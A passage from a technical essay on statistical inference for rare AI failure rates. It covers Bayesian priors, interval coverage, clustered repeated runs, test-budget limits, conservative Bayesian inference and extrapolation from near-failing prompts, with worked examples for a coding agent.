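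Winkler and colleagues reject all of these defaults when a test finds no failures. They object first that the defaults disagree with each other. They also point out that the usual ones are symmetric, so half of the prior probability is on failure rates above 50%. Nobody would believe that a coding agent about to be released is as likely as not to fail more than half the time.

Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a medical scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments.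 Updating this prior with the results from the 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11% and a 0.022% risk for the next patient. When they kept the same prior mean but varied the prior's weight from the equivalent of 1 patient to that of 5,000, the upper limit never exceeded 0.4%.

The informative prior uses relevant knowledge that the rule of three ignores, but it also shows how hard it is to write down a good prior. Because *a* is only 0.042, more than half of the prior probability is on risks below 1 in 100 million, which the doctor never claimed and probably wouldn't accept. Matching an expert's mean and one percentile does not ensure that the rest of the curve is reasonable, and the part near zero matters most when no failures are observed.

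They also argue that a cautious estimate can lead to an incautious decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 negative results. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives a high false-positive rate, which would make her result look like a probable false alarm and put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. They calculated 5.3% using the posterior mean from an informative prior. They recommend reporting the whole posterior and applying caution when making the decision.

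An evaluator could also base the prior on an earlier model's results. In the OpenAI simulation described above, GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 high-severity flags in 54,218 tasks, which would give a Beta(73, 54145) prior. If a new model then completed 3,000 tasks without a flag, the posterior probability that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 would be only about 2.5%, because the old results have 18 times the weight of the new ones. Counting the old results in full would be a mistake, since GPT-6 Astra's measured rate was less than half of Sol's. The evaluator has to decide how much to discount them, or use a hierarchical model to estimate how much rates vary between models.

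Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe a different way to justify a default prior. Jeffreys originally held that a given body of evidence supports only one probability, but later treated the choice of prior as a convention that scientists could settle by "international agreement", as they do units of measurement. For AI evaluations, a shared prior would make developers' reports comparable and prevent each developer from choosing a favorable one, but it would not make the resulting probabilities accurate.

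Kass and Wasserman also warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. Here, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs, even with three thousand runs and only one unknown rate. Changing from the uniform prior to Jeffreys' lowers the upper limit by about 36% when there are no failures, but by only about 1%, from 0.084% to 0.082%, with the 34 flags that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

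### How much data outweighs the prior

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017) proved in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events* that the posterior mean is likely to be close to the true rate p, in percentage terms, once the expected number of failures in n runs, n × p, exceeds some constant. The result holds for priors whose density behaves like a power of p near zero, as every beta density does. The constant depends on the prior and the accuracy required, but not on p, so a failure that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs. The best earlier result required the expected number of failures to grow as p became smaller.

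For the uniform prior, their proof gives a constant of 2/ε³, where ε is both the relative error allowed and the probability of exceeding it. When ε is 20%, the constant is 250 expected failures, or 250,000 runs for an agent that fails once in 1,000. A direct calculation suggests that about 50 expected failures would be enough for the developer, but 3,000 runs of this agent would produce only three on average. Seeing no failures in 3,000 runs can show that high failure rates are implausible, but it can't measure a low rate independently of the prior.

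The result does not hold for every prior. One of their counterexamples is a prior with density proportional to e^(−1/p), which falls so quickly near zero that it almost rules out very low rates. After 3,000 clean runs, the posterior would still peak at a failure rate of about 1.8%. Bringing the peak down to 1 in 1,000 would take about a million clean runs.

### Whether the prior decides the verdict

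A common objection to Bayesian evaluation is that the developer can choose a prior that gives the desired answer. The table tests this for the coding agent, where "safe" means a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It adds a skeptical prior, Beta(2, 198), which represents two failures in 200 earlier runs.

| Prior | Probability safe before testing | After 3,000 clean runs | After 1 failure in 3,000 runs | Clean runs needed for 95% | Chance of a failure in 3,000 more runs after the clean result |
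|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 95.0% | 80.1% | 2,994 | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 2.0% | 98.6% | 88.9% | about 1,920 | 29% |
| Skeptical, Beta(2, 198) | 1.7% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 4,543 | 73% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 9999) | 99.995% | 99.9998% | 99.997% | 0 | 19% |
| 1% on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 1.1% | 99.8% | 80.1% | 794 | 1.6% |

The objection is clearly right about Beta(1, 9999). Under that prior, the agent meets a 95% standard before its first run and would still meet it after six failures in 3,000 runs, an observed rate twice the permitted one. A developer using this rule with 3,000 runs would pass an agent with a true rate of 2 in 1,000 about 61% of the time. Jeffreys' prior reduces the number of clean runs needed by about a third, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 15% chance of completing that many runs without a failure.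 Under the prior with 1% on zero, the same agent would have a 45% chance of completing the number of clean runs required.

The usual reply is that everyone can see the prior and question it. A developer who uses Beta(1, 9999) is claiming knowledge equivalent to 10,000 runs with a single failure, and a reviewer can ask where that knowledge came from. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors only if they have a scientific basis. They also show that an assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that software has a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed it before the testing began.

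A reviewer can also substitute other priors. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that calculate the highest and lowest posterior probability over a set of priors. If the gap is small, the choice of prior within the set hardly matters. A more cautious assessor can require even the worst case to be acceptable. In the table, the probability after 3,000 clean runs ranges from 82.9% to almost 100%, so whether it meets a 95% requirement would depend on the prior. After 4,543 clean runs, all five priors would give at least 95%.

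This kind of check depends on which priors it includes. Someone whose prior is more pessimistic than Beta(2, 198) could reasonably ask for more runs. The developer should publish the priors before testing, since a range chosen afterward could leave out those that give an unfavorable result.

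## Small samples and runs that are not independent

Three thousand runs are affordable when each is a short response to a prompt, but agents cost more to test. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the cost of a single task in some benchmarks at hundreds of dollars. Evaluators on a limited budget may use only a few dozen tasks, or run the same tasks several times. The usual formulas become inaccurate with so few runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

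### Coverage with 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well common intervals work on small benchmarks. Their examples include sets of 15 competition mathematics problems and 75 machine learning competitions. Small samples can also be a problem in large benchmarks, since many consist of small subtasks that need separate analysis.

They simulated the evaluations so that they would know the true success rate. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 datasets in total. They then compared five kinds of interval:

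- The normal-theory interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors.
- The bootstrap interval comes from resampling the observed results 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resampled rates.
- The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within about two standard errors of the observed rate, where each candidate rate supplies its own standard error. It therefore doesn't collapse to a point when there are no failures.
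- The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact one described earlier.
- The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the posterior under a uniform prior.

With 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The normal-theory and bootstrap intervals did worse on smaller samples, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either. They found similar shortfalls in normal-theory intervals for the difference between two models.

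The Bayesian interval was bound to do well in the main simulation, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior. With a matching prior, a credible interval always has its stated coverage on average, so the result is weak evidence of how the interval performs when the prior is wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues test this in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the interval but drew the true success rates from distributions centered on 17%, 50% and 83%, and also fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew. The matching prior in the main simulation therefore seems to matter little for ordinary benchmark scores. But the lowest fixed failure rate they tested was 5%, which is 50 times the coding agent's threshold of 1 in 1,000.

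### A true rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose an agent fails in 0.01% of runs and the developer tests it 100 times. The developer will see no failures 99% of the time. The uniform prior then gives a Beta(1, 101) posterior, whose two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. The lower limit is already above the true rate, and any failure would push it higher, so the interval never contains the true rate and its coverage is zero.

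Averaging over uniformly drawn rates hides this failure, because only about one draw in 4,000 falls below 2.5 in 10,000. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. After a clean result the posterior density is highest at zero, so the cut at the lower end removes the rates that the data support best.

The normal-theory interval does almost as badly, since it contains the true rate only when the developer sees at least one failure, which happens about 1% of the time. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, report coverage of 5.8% for the same true rate with 600 runs. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals start at zero when there are no failures, and each has 99% coverage in the 100-run example.

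McGrath and Burke recommend choosing the sample size so that the margin of error is between 10% and 50% of the expected rate. The choice among the common methods then matters much less. But even the 50% margin requires about 15 expected failures, which means roughly 150,000 runs for this agent.

A *one-sided upper limit* suits the developer's question better, because the developer only needs to show that the rate is not too high. It puts the whole 5% error at the top, so the range below it always includes zero. After 100 clean runs, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 2.9%. That limit is correct for this agent but far too high to show that the agent meets the requirement.

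One-sided limits still differ in how often they fall below the true rate. The table compares 95% upper limits for 3,000 independent runs.

| Method | Limit after no failures | Coverage at 1 in 10,000 | Coverage at 7 in 10,000 | Coverage at 1 in 1,000 | Lowest coverage for rates up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.0 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Uniform prior | 1.0 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
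| Wilson | 0.90 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.64 in 1,000 | 100% | 87.8% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| Normal theory | 0 | 25.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% | near 0% |

Jeffreys' prior gives a lower upper limit, but that limit can be too low. An agent with a true failure rate of 7 in 10,000 has a 12% chance of a clean result, after which the Jeffreys limit is below the true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* describes the one-sided Jeffreys bound as having favorable frequentist properties. That is fair across the full range of rates, but not for rates just above 0.64 in 1,000. The same paper shows that the exact two-sided interval is on average wider than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n. This difference matters little when failures are common, but it is large relative to the upper limit after a clean result, which is only about 3/n.

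*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that researchers usually plot the coverage of two-sided intervals, which makes Wilson's method look better. Good two-sided coverage is therefore not enough to justify using a method for pass decisions. Evaluators can also adjust the Clopper–Pearson interval to their beliefs about the rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) found that these adjusted intervals are shorter and have better coverage near zero than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, but may have poor coverage if the true rate is far from what the evaluator expected. A safety test should catch an agent that fails more often than expected, so the exact limit or the nearly identical uniform-prior limit is the better choice.

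### Repeated runs and similar prompts

The table assumes 3,000 independent runs. Suppose the developer instead runs each of 300 prompts ten times. If some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure, ten runs on one prompt give less information about the average rate than one run on each of ten prompts. Runs on different prompts can also be related in this way if the prompts were written from the same template. Statisticians call each group of related runs a *cluster*.

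The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if runs on the same prompt always have the same outcome. With m runs per cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the developer's 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. Running each prompt 100 times would bring the total to 30,000 runs but raise the effective sample size only to about 2,750. In Kaur's example, which has 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

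Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied repeated ratings of the same item by a language model. On a balanced set of items, ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ratings, which implies a correlation of at least 0.44. Having an AI judge score the same transcript ten times therefore gives an evaluator little more information than one or two scores would.

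How many times to repeat a prompt depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three runs per prompt, which is enough for the majority verdict to match the verdict from 20 runs about 95% of the time. But majority verdicts can miss rare failures, because a prompt that produces one harmful response in 20 is still judged safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate become stable after about 20 to 50 runs. However, an estimate of zero can also look stable, and 50 runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the prompt's failure rate.

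### Why the design effect is only approximate

The design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, but the developer's test depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two agents with the same average failure rate and the same correlation can differ in that probability.

Suppose an agent has an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, runs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, and each of 300 prompts is run ten times. If all the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5.0%. Using the effective sample size in the binomial formula gives 20.6%, but with this average and correlation the true chance must be between 6.5% and 14.2%. It is 14.2% if about 1% of prompts cause a failure in a tenth of their runs and the rest never do. It is 6.5% if 1 prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure and the others do so in 0.09% of their runs.

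Kaur therefore recommends a *beta-binomial model* for rare counts. It gives each prompt its own failure rate and assumes these rates follow a beta distribution. The next table shows the 95% upper bound on the average rate after ten clean runs on each of 300 prompts.

| Correlation within a prompt | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
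| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Clustering weakens the evidence under both methods, and the effective sample size is the more cautious of the two. The developer has to supply the correlation, because a result with no failures gives no estimate of it. If the developer can't rule out a high correlation, the safest option is to use the 300 prompts as the sample size and report a bound of 0.99%.

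### Counting prompts or responses

Repeated runs also make it unclear what a reported rate measures. An early example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Kaur reports that Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts, and that on four of them the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

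But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. The model card doesn't give the exact number, but it reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests that outcomes within a prompt were correlated.

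Kaur argues that the rate per response is the relevant one for deployment, because users receive responses. The rate per prompt may be more relevant to an attacker who can submit the same request five times and keep the worst answer. The rate per prompt also depends on the number of attempts, since a prompt that elicits harm in 10% of responses has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five. For an adaptive search, where each query depends on earlier answers, the unit should be the whole campaign. An evaluator should state the unit, the number of runs per unit and, if possible, the correlation between runs.

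### Models that let prompts differ

A *hierarchical model* estimates the average failure rate and the variation between prompts together. In its simplest beta-binomial form, prompt i has its own failure rate pᵢ, and the number of failures kᵢ in m runs follows from that rate:

- kᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pᵢ)
- pᵢ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the average failure rate over prompts, and φ controls how similar the prompts' failure rates are. The correlation between runs of the same prompt is 1/(φ + 1), so a small φ means most prompts either almost always or almost never cause a failure. A Bayesian evaluator also chooses priors for p and φ.

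Bowyer and colleagues tested this kind of model on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. The Bayesian model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Normal-theory intervals had too little coverage on small samples, even with *clustered standard errors*, a standard adjustment for correlation within groups. The adjusted standard error is also still zero when there are no failures. The Bayesian model again had an advantage because the simulation used that model's priors. In the appendix, Bowyer and colleagues varied the overall success rate, and coverage was still nearly correct. But in the checks with fixed rates, they still drew φ from the distribution the model assumed, so those checks do not show what happens when the assumption about clustering is wrong.

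Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES, a software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. It can estimate the effects of the AI model, the task, the task's difficulty and other factors at the same time. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data.

They applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten runs per task and model. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1. A beta-binomial model scored better than an otherwise identical binomial model on a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy on new data.

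The priors in Luettgau and colleagues' examples suit benchmark scores better than rare failures. In one example, the overall success rate has a standard normal prior on the log-odds scale, which puts 95% of the probability between about 12% and 88%. A success rate of 99.9% lies nearly seven standard deviations from the center. If the developer used this prior for a single unknown failure rate, the probability that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would be only about 5% after 3,000 runs without a failure, compared with 95% under the uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

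The NIST report by Keller and colleagues uses a related method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. A simple version gives each question its own log-odds of failure:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The parameter μ sets the failure rate of a typical question, and σ measures how much questions differ. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. When their assumptions hold, mixed models give narrower intervals than simple averages do for performance on the wider population of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method requires more assumptions about the data, though it also provides some ways to check them.

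Mixed models can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. In NIST's example, the tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one of word problems about simple tables and one of logic problems. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. About 17% of answers were wrong, which provided enough errors for this comparison.

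When failures are rare, the assumed variation between prompts can determine whether the agent meets the requirement. Suppose a typical prompt causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 runs. If σ is 2, the average rate over all prompts is about 0.7 in 1,000, and the agent meets the requirement. If σ is 3, a small share of prompts cause failures so often that the average is nearly 5 in 1,000, and the agent does not meet it. A test with no failures can't distinguish these cases by itself, because every value of σ fits the data perfectly if μ is low enough.

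A few failures are only weak evidence about whether repeated runs of the same prompt are independent. Suppose the developer runs 300 prompts ten times each and sees three failures, all on different prompts. Given three prompts with at least one failure, all three would have exactly one about 99% of the time if the runs were independent, and about 37% of the time under a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1. The likelihood ratio in favor of independence is less than three, so the developer still can't rule out a correlation that noticeably raises the upper bound on the failure rate.

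With a fixed budget, running different prompts is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones. If every run uses a new prompt from the target distribution, the exact bound holds however much the prompts differ.

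## Rates too low for the test budget

Even if every run uses a new prompt, the developer may not be able to do enough runs. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a failure. If the failure rates of concern are low enough, an unacceptable agent is nearly as likely as an acceptable one to complete every run in a fixed budget without a failure.

### What a clean result is worth

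Let pᵤ be a failure rate that the developer would not accept and pₐ a lower rate that they would. Since n independent runs give a clean result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the likelihood ratio between the two rates is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₐ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the agent is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the unacceptable rate.

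Kaur calculates that the ratio is 0.77 for 520 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000. A developer who initially thought the two rates equally probable would lower the probability of the unacceptable one only from 50% to 44%. The prompts separate the rates poorly because the expected number of failures is 0.52 at the unacceptable rate and 0.26 at the acceptable one, so zero failures would be unsurprising at either.

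The test with 2,995 clean runs does better, but not as well as a reader might expect from its 5% error rate. Its likelihood ratio for the same two rates is 0.22, so a developer who started from even odds would still put the probability of the unacceptable rate at 18%. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 instead, the ratio is 0.067 and the probability falls to 6%.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, the developer needs

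n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₐ)]

Kaur's figures show how quickly this grows. In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable one.

| What the clean result must achieve | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unacceptable | 138 runs | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Pass a system at the unacceptable rate at most 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
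| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

### Where a fixed set of prompts stops being informative

Kaur turns the formula around to find the lowest rate that a given budget can address. If the developer can afford at most N runs and the acceptable rate is r times the unacceptable one, the boundary is approximately

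p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / [N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 runs and r = 0.5, the boundary for halving the odds is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. For a rarer failure, no result within that budget can halve the odds, even with no failures and however varied the prompts are. For a tenfold reduction in the odds, the boundary rises to about 1 in 22,000. Comparing the unacceptable rate with a rate of zero, the easiest comparison possible, only halves the boundary.

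The budget of 100,000 runs is an assumption. A developer testing short responses might manage a million, which would lower the boundary tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. Below the boundary, a clean result still gives a valid upper confidence bound, but it can't distinguish an unacceptable rate from one half as high.

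The calculation assumes that runs are approximately independent. Correlation between runs makes a clean result more probable at any given average failure rate, so it raises the boundary. Ten prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 would nearly double the boundary, according to an approximation based on effective sample size. Kaur's result applies to prompts fixed in advance. An adaptive search can provide more evidence per attempt if it succeeds much more often against unacceptable systems than against acceptable ones.

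### When one failure outweighs a clean result

One failure in n runs has a likelihood ratio of

(pᵤ / pₐ) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₐ)]ⁿ⁻¹

For 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, so the single failure raises the odds that the system is unacceptable by 54%. A clean result would lower them by only 23%, so the failure is the stronger evidence. For much rarer harms, a failure nearly doubles the odds and a clean result hardly changes them.

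Kaur finds that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. Above this rate, the clean result is stronger. At 1%, Kaur reports that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale.

That comparison needs care because, at 1%, a clean result and a single failure both favor the acceptable rate. A system at 1% would fail about five times in 520 runs, so a single failure favors the acceptable rate by a factor of almost seven. A single failure favors the higher rate only when the threshold is below twice the crossing rate. For 3,000 runs, the crossing rate is about 0.23 in 1,000, so the coding agent's threshold of 1 in 1,000 is well above even twice that rate. One failure in 3,000 runs favors a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 2.2,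 compared with 4.5 for a clean result.

A failure that the evaluator can reproduce does show that the system can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

### Deriving the standard of evidence from losses

The value of τ should depend on what a mistake costs. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the system has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds O times the likelihood ratio, Kaur obtains

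τ = 1 / (L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and the coding agent needs 9,204 clean runs. The requirement falls to 4,813 runs if only 10% of candidates are unacceptable and rises to 13,595 if 90% are. This is a Bayesian rule, so the reliability of its conclusion depends on the prior odds and the two candidate rates.

Requiring zero failures would be a poor way to meet this standard, because an agent at the acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 1% chance of completing 9,204 runs without a failure. The developer could instead allow up to 15 failures in 30,000 runs. Fifteen failures would also give a likelihood ratio just under 0.01, and an agent at 1 in 2,000 has about a 57% chance of having 15 or fewer.

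### Eight public test suites

Kaur compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The audit assumes the failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite, so it measures what the sample sizes can support rather than the quality of the prompts. It also mixes different kinds of test. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

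If a system fails on 1% of prompts, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many, but none has enough for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A system with that rate would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a failure 73% of the time.

A suite can be large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% but too small to show that the model is better than its predecessor, because comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Among the suites, the power to detect a reduction from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for the 2,100 questions in a Chinese subset of SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

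For harms whose rates may fall below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers say so and rely on other evidence. Each available source of that evidence uses an assumption in place of test runs.

### Stating only a few prior beliefs

Engineers often know something about a system before testing it, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior distribution. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) develop *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that gives the least favorable answer among the priors that fit those beliefs.

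In their main example, the assessor states two beliefs about the failure rate p:

- With probability θ, the system meets an engineering goal ε, so p ≤ ε.
- The rate cannot be below some tiny limit, because even perfect software runs on hardware that can break.

The claim to support is that p is at most p₀, a less demanding threshold than ε. After n clean runs, the least favorable prior has just two possible rates. It puts all of the probability θ at ε, because that is the rate within the goal that makes a clean result least probable. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p₀, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean result. This gives

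P(p ≤ p₀ | n clean runs) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to autonomous vehicles, using the figure for human drivers from the RAND study, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as p₀. The goal ε is a rate 100 times lower. A posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the required distance is approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p₀ − ε)

With θ = 90%, the logarithm is 0.747 and the result is 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that the classical test requires. With θ = 10%, the result is 476 million miles. The two approaches require almost the same distance when θ is about 50%.

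The same calculation applies to the coding agent. If the developer is 90% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then 830 clean runs give at least a 95% probability that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. The earlier example, in which every agent failed at exactly one of those two rates, gave the same number of runs. That example is the worst case for anyone who holds only this one belief about the failure rate.

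The resulting Bayesian guarantee holds for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still has the same 44% chance of passing as in that example. The guarantee depends on θ, so the developer needs to justify the value chosen. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the record of similar systems, and separate safety mechanisms simple enough for engineers to verify. The method cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however many clean runs there are.

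The developer's choice of lowest possible failure rate hardly matters if no run fails, but it can become the most important input after one failure. The least favorable prior then assumes that if the agent meets its goal, its rate is at that lowest value, where a failure would be extremely unlikely. The observed failure is therefore strong evidence that the rate is unacceptable. If the developer sets the lowest possible rate at 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement from 830 runs to about 7,660. If they set it at 1 in a billion, the requirement is about 14,560. In the paper's example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 6 billion under the uniform prior.

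A pessimistic prior chosen by hand cannot replace this calculation, because the worst prior depends on the quantity of interest. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the probability that p is below a threshold differs from the worst prior for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for a third quantity, the probability that the software will run without failure in future.

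The approach can also carry evidence from one version of a system to the next. Suppose version A has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If version B is certainly no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure of this, B needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than A needed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparent paradox to the assessor having a strong belief about A's engineering goal but a weaker one about how B compares with A. AI developers often argue that evidence from an earlier model carries over to an updated one, and the example shows that the amount of further testing depends heavily on how certain they are that the update did no harm.

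These figures all assume that miles or runs are independent and have a constant failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated.

### Extrapolating from prompts that almost fail

When a test of a language model produces no harmful responses, an evaluator can often learn more than that from the same prompts, because some come much closer to producing harm than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures at a larger scale.

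A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a response sampled for that prompt shows the behavior being tested. If the behavior is producing one specific harmful sentence, the evaluator can calculate this chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but for a broader behavior, the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling many responses.

The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher scores. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

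Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces harm with probability q of 1 in a million, and for the worst of 1,000 prompts q is 1 in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 prompts would produce harm about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer would have a warning even though every response so far was harmless.

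Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

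They also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would contain a specific harmful sentence, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. From 1,000 prompts, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20 (1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 300 for the log-normal method.

These errors are small next to the range of the forecasts, but too large to determine whether an agent is just above or just below a threshold. The method has no frequentist or Bayesian guarantee, and Jones and colleagues do not attach uncertainty estimates to individual forecasts. It assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers simulated deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of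 queries, but they could not check this.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another way to save runs is to test an altered version of the system that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the response under the original model / its probability under the altered model

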